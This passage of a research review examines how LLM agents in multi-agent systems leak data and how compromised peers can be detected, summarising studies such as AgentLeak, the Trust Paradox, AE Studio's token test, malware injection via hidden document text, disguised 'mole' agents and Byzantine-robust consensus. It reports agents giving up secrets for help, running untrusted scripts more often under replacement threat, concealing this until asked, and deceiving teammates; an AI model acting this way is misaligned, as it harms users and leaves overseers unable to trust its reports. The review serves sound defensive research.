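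Liu and colleagues did not measure how much the missing connections hurt the agents' work. In their example task, agents explain what a unique identifier on an adoption certificate is for, which they can do without seeing anyone's certificate. Cutting connections would do more harm in a task like the HiddenBench emergency, where the agents needed one another's facts.

Sparse layouts also make lying agents harder to outvote. With unsigned messages and the minimum number of agents, Lamport and colleagues' method needs a direct connection between every pair, and that layout generally leaked the most in MAMA. In a chain, one hijacked agent in the middle can alter or stop everything that passes through it. Signatures ease this conflict between limiting leaks and outvoting liars, because an agent can't alter a signed message it relays without being noticed. Honest agents can then reach agreement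 as long as some path of honest agents connects them. A company that wants few connections therefore has a strong reason to make its agents sign their messages.

### What outside rules miss

Labels are only as reliable as the people or programs that set them. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the test suite used it, but a company can't know which fields future attacks will use. They suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. They also suggest marking a document as trusted after a detector finds no injected instructions in it. This would allow more work to proceed, but the guarantee would again depend on a program that can be wrong.

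Whoever sets the labels must decide in advance who will need the data, and the 9/11 Commission criticised the assumption that anyone can know this. An agent that discovers a good reason to share something can't share it if the rules forbid it. The company could let the agent ask a person for an exception, but frequent requests would bring back the delays and careless approvals that need-to-know causes.

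Free text is another weak point. A filter that looks for secrets in messages can miss a paraphrase, as RECONS often did. FIDES avoids this by labelling everything a model writes, whatever the wording, but the protection ends when text enters a system that doesn't keep the labels. For example, if the mail agent copies an answer into an ordinary email, the supplier's mail program won't have the label that restricts who may read it.

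Some agents communicate by sharing their models' internal working memory instead of text. This saves computation, but the memory can carry private information that never appears in any message, so a rule applied only to messages would miss it. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on this shared memory succeeded 87% of the time in one set-up with a small open model. They trained a filter that alters the memory before an agent shares it, which reduced the figure to 22% and barely affected performance on the task.

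Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues more broadly that a control at one layer of a system can't detect an attack at another. For instance, limiting who can message whom does nothing about a model that someone tampered with during training. The company would therefore need several kinds of control, each with its own drawbacks.

Voting and secret sharing have a more basic problem with AI agents, which is that copies running on the same model share its flaws. The bound n ≥ 3f + 1 applies whatever makes the agents fail, but a company can rely on it only if more than f failures at once are unlikely. Suppose four copies of the ledger agent each have a 2% risk of being compromised. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least two copies are compromised is 0.23%. If half of each copy's risk comes from a flaw that all four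 share, the chance rises to about 1.1%, so the risk of a false result is only about half that of using one copy. Neither adding copies nor splitting a key among them protects against the shared flaw.

The company could use different models, though some attacks work on several. It could also give one share to a simple program that checks the payment against fixed limits, or to a person in the finance team. Both can also be attacked, but white text in an email that takes over a language model is unlikely to affect them in the same way.

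## How often sharing with peers turns into a leak

How strictly a company needs to limit what its agents share depends partly on how often they leak without limits. Published figures range from 0% of runs for one model to 96% for another. Much of the difference comes from what researchers count as a leak. Some count any sensitive fact an agent shares that the recipient didn't need for its task, while others count only secrets an agent reveals after being told to keep them.

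### Over-sharing in ordinary work

The most detailed figures come from AgentLeak, the test suite that treats any unnecessary disclosure as a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues built 1,000 scenarios, 250 each for healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical scenario, the agents hold 29 sensitive fields, but the task requires only three. Two specialists rated every field, and a field counted as permitted only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it.

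The researchers ran each scenario on five models, with a single agent and then with a coordinator and a worker. After they discarded 21 failed or incomplete runs, 4,979 pairs remained.

| Where unnecessary sensitive data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output of the single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of the two-agent team | 27.2% |
| The team's shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
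| Anywhere in the team's output, memory or messages | 68.9% |

Dividing the work between two agents made the final answer cleaner but increased total exposure. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the cleaner answers may have little to do with the division of work, because the coordinator also received a more structured task description.

In 41.7% of runs, the final output was clean but the messages or memory leaked. The paper calls this the share of violations that a check on final outputs would miss, but it is a share of all runs, including those without any leak. Among the runs that leaked somewhere, such a check would have missed about 60%.

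All five models leaked more often through messages to other agents than through final outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked through messages in 28.1% of runs, GPT-4o in 76.8% and Mistral Large in 96.2%. GPT-4o had the largest gap between the two channels, with only 17.2% of its final outputs leaking. Its developers may have trained it more thoroughly against leaking to users than against leaking to other agents. Leak rates also depended on the type of work, and healthcare messages leaked in 87.1% of runs.

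A smaller test, with 100 scenarios for each model, covered two more channels. Agents sent unnecessary private data to outside tools in 62 to 86% of scenarios, and the system's logs leaked even more often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 74% for tools and 85% for logs. The logs include the agent's reasoning, so they can contain private data that the agent considered but decided not to send. If the logs of the ledger agent in the invoice pipeline also included its reasoning, a peer that could read them could learn things the ledger agent had deliberately left out of its messages.

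All five models date from 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times since. Newer models still vary widely, as Ogundoyin and Ikram found with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

AgentLeak is also weaker evidence about sharing between peers than its figures suggest, because its main experiment used only two-agent teams of a coordinator and a worker. A coordinator has authority over its worker and usually has to describe the task to it, so it has more reason to pass on the whole background than the ledger agent has when the mail agent asks a question.

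### Leaks without an attacker

Half of the scenarios had no attacker. In a quarter, a weak attacker could plant malicious text or false data in sources that the agents read. In the rest, a strong attacker controlled a tool or one of the agents. The results were almost the same in all three groups.

| Attacker | Final output | Messages | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 69.3% | 46.4% |
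| Weak | 28.4% | 70.6% | 48.2% |
| Strong | 26.8% | 66.3% | 45.9% |

The agents therefore seem to have over-shared by default. When one agent hands work to another, the easiest way to make sure nothing is missing is to send everything, and nothing in the software discouraged this. The comparison is rough because the three groups contained different tasks. But Ogundoyin and Ikram also found that adding an attacker only slightly changed how far information spread.

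El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that attacks push the risk well beyond its ordinary level, but most of the leaks they count as successful attacks would probably have happened without one. About 69% of runs leaked with no attacker, and they count an attack as successful if any sensitive field leaks through any channel, whether or not the attack caused the leak. By that measure, 79.9% of attacks succeeded, with the highest rate, 82.9%, for attacks that exploit coordination between agents.

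In smaller tests without attackers or defences, messages leaked in only 28 to 35% of runs on four popular frameworks (software kits for building agent teams). The paper attributes the gap between these rates and the main experiment's 68.8% to the attacks in the main experiment. That explanation can't be right either, because messages leaked in 69.3% of the main experiment's runs without an attacker.

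The tasks may explain the gap. To test defences, the researchers used a smaller set of scenarios without attackers, chosen because the tasks called for more disclosure. Before they added any defence, 48% of final outputs leaked but 31% of internal channels did, the reverse of the main result. These tasks might explain why the outputs leaked more, but not why the internal channels leaked less. Neither 30% nor 69% is a reliable estimate of how often a company's own agents would over-share, so the company would have to measure that on its own work.

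The same tests suggest that a general instruction does little to protect messages. Telling agents to respect privacy reduced leaks in final outputs from 48% to 19%, but leaks in internal channels only from 31% to 29%. A filter on final outputs reduced leaks there to 1% but had no effect on internal channels, which it didn't check.

Filtering the internal channels worked much better. In a trial with 120 scenarios, a program that removed forbidden fields from messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks that the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents no longer received information they needed. Much of the leaked data was therefore unnecessary for the work. But when the researchers forbade agents to share any sensitive data in 50 other scenarios, the agents completed only 35 to 65% of their tasks.

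### One field or the whole file

AgentLeak counts a run as a leak whether the agent reveals one unnecessary phone number or a patient's complete record. El Yagoubi and colleagues designed a score that gives more weight to serious leaks, but their main experiment recorded only whether each channel leaked, so the 68.8% could consist mostly of minor leaks or mostly of serious ones.

Suppose that a scenario contains 26 fields that the agent shouldn't share, and that each one slips into a message independently with probability q. The chance that at least one of them leaks is

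1 − (1 − q)^26

This equals 68.8% when q is about 4.4%. So an agent could leave out any given forbidden field more than 95% of the time and still leak in more than two-thirds of runs. An agent that sent no forbidden fields in 31.2% of runs and the entire file in the other 68.8% would get the same score.

In the invoice pipeline, the first agent might add a supplier's phone number to a list of unpaid invoices. The second would regularly send every supplier's bank details. A company would need to know which agent it had to say how much information a hijacked peer would receive.

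The researchers counted a message as revealing a field even if it only paraphrased the value. Of 226 leaks they sorted by type, 184 were paraphrases, such as "Account balance exceeds $50,000" in place of the exact figure. Searching for exact values would have missed these, so they used a small language model to judge whether a message conveyed the protected fact.

On labelled samples, this judge missed 7.4% of leaks and raised false alarms on 4.8% of clean passages. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leak rates lower bounds because of the misses, but false alarms raise the measured rates. If errors were independent, a run with ten clean passages would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. However, an expert who reviewed 100 of the flagged leaks agreed with 94 of them, so false alarms are unlikely to account for much of the total.

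### How trust changes disclosure

An agent might share less with a recipient it doubts. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with pairs of agents. One agent, the custodian, held sensitive information. The other, the seeker, asked for help with a task that required some or none of that information. The researchers set the custodian's trust in the seeker at 0.1 (low), 0.5 (default) or 0.9 (high).

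In the main example from Xu and colleagues, a project manager needs only the total cost of a team for next quarter's budget, while the custodian has everyone's name, job title, salary and home address. They expected a distrustful custodian to give the total, one with default trust to add the average salary for each role, and a very trusting one to send the list of names and salaries.

They wrote 19 scenarios, set in companies, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony, and recorded 1,488 exchanges. Their over-exposure rate is the share of exchanges in which the custodian revealed more than the task required.

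| Model and framework | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B, AgentScope | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 26.1% | 46.2% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 37.9% | 55.0% | 55.7% |

Over-exposure rose with trust in every row. In all but one, most of the increase came between low and default trust, so these custodians gave away a lot without any special reason to trust the seeker. The exception was Llama-3-8B, a small model whose over-exposure rose sharply at high trust. The framework also mattered, with DeepSeek over-sharing about three times as often in AutoGen as in AgentScope at low trust.

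The averages hide a lot of variation between scenarios. DeepSeek in AutoGen over-shared 80% of the time in one company scenario at low trust and only 40% at high trust. The 1,488 exchanges were spread across 19 scenarios, three trust levels and six pairings of model and framework, which leaves about four per combination, so results for single scenarios are unreliable.

A more serious weakness is that the experiment partly built in its own result. When Xu and colleagues raised the custodian's stated trust in the seeker, they also loosened the checks on disclosure and let the custodian give more detail. Those changes would themselves lead an agent to reveal more, so the figures can't separate the effect of trust on the model's judgement from the effect of weaker controls.

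Some of what the study counts as over-exposure may also have been sensible. In one scenario, a gold company's warehouse catches fire, and the manager can't move all the gold alone. An employee offers to help and asks for the warehouse password, which the manager was told to keep secret. In AgentScope, GPT and DeepSeek never revealed the password at low trust and always revealed it at default and high trust. Revealing it breaks the instruction, but a human manager would probably tell a trusted employee rather than let the gold burn. Disclosure also meets the threshold, p < B / (B + L), because the benefit is large and the employee is unlikely to be a thief.

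Plausible requests led to more over-exposure than obvious attacks. The rate was 41% when the seeker made an urgent or unexpected request, and 20% when it impersonated somebody or gave openly malicious instructions. The hijacked mail agent's request for "full context" is plausible because it concerns a real invoice and comes from a familiar colleague.

Xu and colleagues call their result a paradox because they think trust also helps agents complete their tasks. As support, they give success rates for Llama-3-8B of about 5%, 22% and 71%, but these are identical to its over-exposure rates. The chart they cite for task success also shows over-exposure. The study is therefore evidence that agents disclose more when trust is high and checks are loose, but it gives no usable measure of how much the extra disclosure helps them complete their tasks.

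They also tested two defences. One splits the sensitive information among several custodians, as in secret sharing. The other adds a guardian agent, which checks each reply before the custodian sends it and can approve it, cut it down, block it or ask for verification. The averages in the last column weight the three trust levels equally.

| Model and defence | Low trust | Default trust | High trust | Average |
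|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, none | 12% | 42% | 50% | 35% |
| DeepSeek, split information | 21% | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 10% | 33% | 40% | 28% |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 5% | 22% | 71% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B, split information | 15% | 25% | 38% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian | 9% | 24% | 36% | 23% |

Both defences helped most at high trust. At low trust, splitting the information made over-exposure more common, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the extra messages the custodians had to exchange. Those messages contained no personal data, but they still counted as slight exposure under the strict measure. For Llama-3-8B, neither defence helped at low or default trust.

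Xu and colleagues favour splitting as the main defence because it does the most to stop leakage from varying with trust. They measure this by the variance of the over-exposure rate across the three trust levels, which splitting reduced by 79.5% for DeepSeek. But part of that reduction came from an increase in over-exposure at low trust. The average rate fell by only about 13%, and the guardian reduced it more than splitting did for both models. They recommend using the two defences together, although they tested them only separately.

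### Secrets in exchange for help

In that experiment, custodians who said too much could harm only their own side. In November 2026, the technology company AE Studio tested what agents do when a leak would get them something they need. The AI Alignment Foundation published the results as *AI agents give up their secrets under the influence of swarms*. The study was preliminary and came from a two-day internal hackathon.

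AE Studio gave nine coding agents a faulty pricing service to repair and an access token to protect, and told them plainly that the token was confidential. A solution was available on a forum with 24 other bots, but to get it, an agent first had to post the token and run an installation script, according to 24 Канал's *Исследование показало, как ИИ-агенты раскрывают секреты под давлением других ботов*, a Ukrainian news report on the study.

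On this forum, agents posted the token in 15% of 181 runs and ran the script in 24%. On an ordinary help board, where nobody demanded anything in return, they posted the token in one of 43 runs (2%) and never ran a script. The 2% rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single run. Still, if the forum and the help board had the same effect and the two sets of runs were otherwise alike, chance would produce a gap this large in token posting only about 1.5% of the time.

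Posting the token was a clearer failure than anything AgentLeak counts. The agents knew it was secret, had explicit instructions not to share it, and gave it to strangers. In AgentLeak, an agent might include a diagnosis in a message without considering whether the recipient needed it.

The results also depended heavily on the model. GPT-6.1-Sol kept the token in all 50 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, which are cheaper than many leading commercial models, accounted for a large share of the leaks. The overall figure of 15% therefore reflects AE Studio's choice of models more than the behavior of agents in general. Fifty clean runs don't prove that GPT-6.1-Sol is safe, because a model that leaked 6% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 50 runs without a leak.

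When AE Studio told agents that this was their last attempt and that another model would replace them if they failed, 34% ran the untrusted script, compared with 19% of agents that were not threatened. Udinmwen (2026), in *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, calls this a doubling, although it is closer to 1.8 times. Running the script was probably more dangerous than posting the token, because a malicious script could copy anything else the agent could access.

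Few agents reported what they had done unless asked. 24 Канал reports that of the 43 that gave up the token, eight told the user unprompted and the others admitted it only when the user asked directly. Agents volunteered 15 of the 117 cases in which they ran a script, and acknowledged 109 after a direct question. These counts must include runs outside the main comparison, since 15% of 181 is about 27. A company that waited for its agents to report leaks would have missed most of these cases, but could have found nearly all of them by asking.

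The two boards differed in whether something had to be given in return for help, so the experiment is better evidence about bargaining than about the influence of a large group. A single bot with a convincing offer might have been as effective. In the invoice pipeline, the hijacked mail agent could try the same thing by offering to correct a failed payment run if the ledger agent gives it the database password.

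AE Studio advises keeping keys and other critical secrets out of the environment where agents work. Nobody could then persuade the ledger agent to post the password, because the agent would never have it.

### Tests on live systems

All these experiments used artificial tasks that ended after one exchange or a short piece of work. Agents that stay active for weeks, with real accounts and lasting memories, have more opportunities to leak information, and more people try to extract it from them.

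The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had persistent memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file systems and the ability to run commands on a computer. The twenty researchers sent them both harmless and hostile requests. The agent that forwarded the email with the social security number had just refused to give that number, but AgentLeak would record only a single leak. The case study also shows the refusal, but it can't provide a leak rate.

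Microsoft Research tested a live platform with more than 100 agents belonging to different users. A single malicious message passed from agent to agent and extracted private data at each step. It also drew in agents that had no part in the original exchange. The researchers warn that actions that look harmless when they test an agent alone can set off a chain reaction in a network. They saw early signs that some networks became more resistant to such attacks, but consider defence an unsolved problem.

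A low leak rate per exchange can become a serious problem in a network. Suppose a message persuades each agent that reads it with probability q, and each persuaded agent sends it to k others. Each persuaded agent then persuades q × k more on average, so the message tends to spread when q × k is above 1. If q is 15%, the message tends to die out when k is 6 (q × k = 0.9) and to spread when k is 7 (q × k = 1.05).

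The agents in the Microsoft test may not have behaved this regularly, and the 15% is only an illustration. But the model suggests why a test on one pair of agents can miss the danger. A message that worked 15% of the time would usually die out quickly in the invoice pipeline, where no agent has more than four others to write to, but it might keep spreading on a platform with 100 agents.

Leaks can also become more common because agents imitate one another. In *Got a Secret?*, the May 2026 study, agents became more willing to share sensitive details after their peers had done so, which suggests that a team's leak rate isn't fixed. AgentLeak's main experiment used teams of only two agents, which gave such habits little chance to develop. If the mail agent sees the matching agent post a supplier's full record in a shared channel on Monday, it may post another supplier's record on Tuesday, even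 though neither agent is compromised.

### From exposure to harm

El Yagoubi and colleagues separate three things that people often call a leak. The first is a breach of policy, in which an agent shares more than the task requires. The second is added risk, because the extra copy could later reach somebody who shouldn't have it. The third is a breach of confidentiality, in which the information reaches an unauthorised party. The studies differ in which of these they measure.

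| Study | What it records | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | Any sensitive field that the task doesn't require | Usually a loyal agent in the same team |
| Xu and colleagues | Anything beyond the minimum the task requires | A seeker that the custodian trusts to a set degree |
| AE Studio | A secret that the agent had orders to keep | Outside bots that demand it |
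| Microsoft Research | Private data that a malicious message extracts | Whoever started the attack |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Individual failures, without a rate | Often a stranger or a hostile researcher |

The two studies with the highest figures mostly measure exposure. The other three come closer to measuring harm, because someone without a right to the information obtains it. None of the five measures the resulting damage, such as stolen money or a patient's distress. The secrets were generally invented for the tests or, in AE Studio's case, worthless outside them.

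Exposure can still matter when no recipient is compromised. European data-protection law requires organisations to process only the personal data they need, and American health-privacy rules contain a similar standard. El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that a message with a patient's full record might break such rules even if no outsider reads it, although they leave the legal question to regulators and lawyers.

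A company that worries mainly about attackers has to multiply the rate of over-sharing by the chance that a peer is compromised. If agents over-share in 69% of exchanges and 2% of peers are compromised, unnecessary data reaches a compromised peer in about 1.4% of exchanges (0.69 × 0.02).

This calculation treats the two chances as independent, but a compromised peer can request specific information. AE Studio's agents posted their token about seven times as often when the other bots demanded it. AgentLeak found no such increase, probably because its agents were already sending so much without a request. The calculation is therefore reasonable for facts that agents routinely include, such as a supplier's contact details, but it underestimates the risk for information they normally protect, such as passwords.

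It also covers only the moment the message arrives. A message that stays in shared memory or a log remains available to anyone who takes over an agent later. If an attacker has a 2% chance of gaining access to the shared memory each month, bank account details that the ledger agent posts there have a 2% chance of exposure in the first month but about a 22% chance over a year. Deleting old messages every month would reduce the risk for each item to about 2%, without changing what the agents tell one another.

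## Whether honest agents can recognise a compromised peer

Most questions about disclosure are hard because the ledger agent does not know which of its peers are compromised. It has to rely on trust, which may have little to do with whether a peer is compromised. In the Trust Paradox study, for example, custodians revealed more when the researchers raised the custodians' stated trust in the seeker. Telling trusted peers more protects information only if the agent usually trusts compromised peers less than sound ones.

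### Why most accusations can be wrong

Suppose that 2% of peers are compromised, and that a check catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of sound peers. Among 1,000 peers, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged peers, about 27%, are compromised. The check rarely flags any given sound peer, but there are so many sound peers that they make up most of those flagged.

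If the company cuts off every flagged peer, it loses 49 sound agents to stop 18 compromised ones. This is worthwhile only if leaving a compromised agent connected does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as cutting off a sound one (49/18). That may well be true of an agent that can move money. But the invoice pipeline has only one mail agent, and without it no invoices arrive. Clearing the flagged agent's memory and restarting it is less disruptive, although this won't correct a misaligned agent.

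Telling flagged peers less also disrupts work less than cutting them off. With the invented gains and losses in the earlier example, the ledger agent should send the mail agent the list of unpaid invoices only if the risk that the mail agent is compromised is below 17%, and the total owed only if it is below 33%. A flag raises the risk from 2% to 27%, so the ledger agent should hold back the list but can still send the total. If the mail agent passes the check, the risk falls to about 0.2% (2 in 933), which is still slightly too high for sharing the supplier's bank account.

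Repeating the check can make matters worse if the ledger agent acts on any single flag. If the check runs on every message and its errors are independent, 64% of sound peers will get at least one flag within 20 messages. Agreement between different checks is more informative. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flags the peer, the probability that the peer is compromised rises from 27% to 87%. But two checks that run on the same language model may well make the same mistakes.

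### Agents that hide their intentions

How accurate real checks are depends on how well the bad peer hides. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, placed one malicious agent in teams that answered questions and wrote code. The malicious agent stayed polite and kept to its role while it did one of four things:

- In suboptimal fixation, it kept arguing for a defensible but inferior solution, such as code with far too many safety checks.
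- In reframing misalignment, it steered the team towards a related problem that the user hadn't asked about.
- In fake injection, it presented false claims as common knowledge, for example by recommending a software library that doesn't exist.
- In execution delay, it raised needless concerns, which wasted time and computation but left the answers mostly correct.

Their detection method, AgentXposed, uses a language model to score each agent from 1 to 10 on the six traits of the HEXACO personality model, which include honesty-humility. It bases the first scores on the agent's role and early messages and updates them as the work continues. If an agent's scores drift by more than one point on average, AgentXposed questions the agents, basing each question on earlier answers. Xie and colleagues adapted this step from the Reid technique, a police interrogation method. AgentXposed needs only what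 agents write and do in the open, so an ordinary peer could in principle use it.

The table shows how each behaviour affected the scores of peer-to-peer teams on a coding test. These teams scored 84% without an attacker. The last two columns give the range of detection results across three team layouts on multiple-choice questions.

| Hidden behaviour | Coding accuracy | Malicious agents caught | Accusations that were right |
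|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal fixation | 74% | 74–78% | 81–84% |
| Reframing misalignment | 51% | 66–70% | 77–79% |
| Fake injection | 55% | 66–68% | 77–79% |
| Execution delay | 77% | 56–64% | 75–78% |

AgentXposed did much better against two kinds of undisguised attack, detecting as many as 95% of the attacking agents in teams with a coordinator. Execution delay was the hardest of the four behaviours to detect in every team layout, and all four were harder to detect in peer-to-peer teams than in layered ones, where agents had narrower roles.

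The figures in the last column would be worse in a real company, because every test team contained a malicious agent. Assuming each team had three members, the peer-to-peer results for execution delay imply that AgentXposed accused about 9% of honest agents. At that rate, if only 2% of agents were compromised, about 12% of its accusations would be correct, compared with 76% in the test.

Xie and colleagues also compared two responses to an agent caught in suboptimal fixation. Removing the agent raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several of the knowledge and arithmetic tests, but lowered it in coding, perhaps because the team had lost a useful member. Reminding the agent of its role and task instead raised coding accuracy by 2 to 4 points. A reminder therefore makes sense when the only danger is a bad answer, but less sense when the agent might leak something like a bank account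 number, because a reminder can't undo a leak.

All the agents in these tests ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models may be better at spotting a disguised peer, but they may also be better at disguising themselves.

### Harmful commands from other agents

An agent might also recognise a compromised peer by what it asks for. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether 18 models would run a command that installed malware. The models were current in July 2025 and included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models. The command came from a user, from white text hidden in a document, or from another agent that had read such a document.

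Of 18 models, 17 ran the command at least once when it came from a user, 15 when it came from a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than people. But these totals only weakly support that conclusion, because a model counted as vulnerable if any one of up to 18 attempts succeeded. Only three models never ran the command from a document, and only one of them, Llama 4, also refused the user every time.

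The detailed results are more persuasive. The researchers ran six versions of the attack up to three times each. The table shows how many versions succeeded against five of the models.

| Model | From a user | From a document | From another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
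| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Trust in other agents may not explain the whole difference. When the command came from a user or a document, suspicious text surrounded it, such as an order to ignore everything the model knew. The intermediary agent removed this text and passed on only the command, so the receiving agent had less reason for suspicion. The receiving agent was also told that other agents would call on it to carry out operations. This made the sender closer to a coordinator than to a peer without authority, so the mail agent might have less success with the ledger agent.

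Whether the attack worked also depended on the receiving agent's tools. The researchers gave three of the models a tool that could only test a network connection, and hid the harmful command after the address to test. When the request came from another agent, all three extracted the address and ignored the rest. But when the tool was a file-search program that can also run other programs, all three carried out the attack. Limiting what an agent can do may therefore protect it even when it fails to recognise a bad request.

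Newer tests suggest something similar but don't repeat the comparison between people and peers. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, from May 2026, found that agents with lower status complied more often with unsafe requests from another agent, though some of these requests were mild, such as one for a dirty joke. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents took on requests they saw in a shared channel, even when a rule required the requesters to go through an administrator. Telling the helpers to do only their own tasks was effective against this.

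The live agents in *Agents of Chaos* also judged requests mostly by how suspicious they looked. They disclosed 124 email records to someone who wasn't their owner, but refused to transfer their own configuration files. The requests came from people, but a hijacked peer could also ask for something that looks routine.

### Six malicious agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group of seven language-model agents can reach the right answer without first working out which of them are malicious, even when six are. This seems to contradict the classical bound, under which seven agents can withstand only two liars.

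The "malicious" agents in their first experiment were weaker models given the same instruction as the honest agent, to be a helpful assistant. The honest agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and the other six on GPT-3.5-turbo. Each test used ten questions that the researchers had chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak models wrong. On the maths questions, the group reached the right answer 70 to 90% of the time, depending on the layout. But 63 to 71% of the agents' first answers were already right, which would be impossible if the six malicious agents always answered wrongly.

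A later experiment was harder, because all six weaker agents started with the wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right, and gave more weight to answers with higher estimates. This rule selected the right answer to every question in every layout, but the agents didn't always adopt it. When they formed a chain, four of the seven still had the wrong answer at the end.

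The bound still holds because Lamport and colleagues considered a different problem, in which recipients can't check a message for themselves, such as a general's order. An agent that receives a wrong answer to a maths problem can work through the problem again. In the invoice pipeline, the ledger agent can check an invoice's total itself, but it can't work out by reasoning whether the supplier has confirmed the invoice.

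The bound also has to hold whatever the liars do. Zheng and colleagues' weaker agents didn't coordinate their lies, tell different peers different things or exaggerate their confidence, so success against them doesn't show that a group could withstand a determined attacker.

### Scoring the message instead of trusting the sender

Zheng and colleagues also tested a version in which agents state their own confidence, and their peers give more weight to confident answers. An attacker can exploit this by always claiming to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, therefore have each recipient judge the answers itself. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, works in rounds:

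1. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours, the agents it can exchange messages with.
2. It scores its own answer and each neighbour's answer from 0 to 1, ignoring any confidence the sender claims.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the largest number of bad neighbours the system is designed to withstand.
4. It revises its answer in light of those that remain, or keeps it if none is better.

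Suppose that F is 1 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. It discards the answer scored 0.2. If the bad neighbour sent that answer, only reliable answers remain. If the bad neighbour sent the answer scored 0.6 instead, the bad answer remains, but it scored higher than the discarded answer, which came from a reliable agent.

Lee and colleagues prove the general result that every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. They also show that discarding messages never splits the network into isolated parts if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group includes an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside it. The final answer can still be wrong, because an agent that scores answers badly can keep a wrong one and discard a right one.

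They compared the two approaches in groups of seven, with attackers that gave weak answers and claimed complete confidence. The table shows how often the majority answer was right, with ranges across network layouts.

| Test | Attackers | Trusting stated confidence | Scoring by the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition maths problems | 1 of 7 | 35–43% | 79–80% |
| AIME 2025 (harder maths) | 1 of 7 | 0% | 77–83% |
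| HMMT-25 (harder maths) | 3 of 7 | 10% | 93% |

Having each recipient score the answers clearly worked better. In the HMMT-25 test, the four honest agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong 2026 model, and solved every problem before exchanging messages but only 93% afterwards. Even with the filter, they would have scored slightly higher by ignoring their peers. The weaker honest agents in the first test improved by 4 to 13 percentage points in every layout.

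The method takes more computation, since seven agents need 91 calls to a language model over six rounds. Lee and colleagues tested it against only one kind of attacker, in groups of seven or nine agents, and only on questions with definite answers. The method's advantage for cautious agents is that they discard messages rather than peers. If they discard a good message by mistake, they lose one useful answer, but the sender can still contribute to the next round.

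*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which a separate panel of evaluators rates every answer on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The system combines their ratings with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the ratings. A few extreme ratings move the geometric median much less than they can move an average.

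In an example with eight honest evaluators, the system chose a correct answer even when up to six dishonest evaluators gave a bad answer full marks and every other answer zero. With seven dishonest evaluators, it chose the bad answer. The bad answer contained an advertisement and altered numbers, so honest evaluators could easily recognise it. They were less reliable with ordinary mistakes, and ranked one wrong answer above a correct one.

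### Track records and internal activity

An agent can also become compromised after a long period of good work, as the mail agent did when it opened the email. *DART* (2026) tests a reputation system against this kind of change. Three malicious agents worked normally alongside 19 honest ones for 30 rounds and then began to attack. Checks on single tasks flagged only 21.9% of executions, but the system eventually isolated all three attackers without isolating any honest agents.

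This shows the value of combining weak evidence. If each bad task had an independent 21.9% chance of raising a flag, ten bad tasks would raise at least one flag about 92% of the time. But a longer record also gives honest agents more chances to be wrongly flagged. The test included only 19 honest agents, too few to rule this out. A system that wrongly isolated 15% of honest agents would still have about a 5% chance of isolating none of the 19.

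A company that runs its own models can also look inside them. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents AcMAS, which records a model's internal activity as it finishes each response. It averages this activity over normal work and flags an agent whose activity differs too much from the average. When agents worked at their own pace, AcMAS scored 0.93 on a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.38 for detectors based on the pattern of messages.

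AcMAS can also push a flagged agent's internal activity back towards normal. Teams completed 97% of their tasks when the system did this, compared with 83% when it isolated flagged agents. After a false alarm, correcting the agent is probably better than isolating it, since the agent can keep working.

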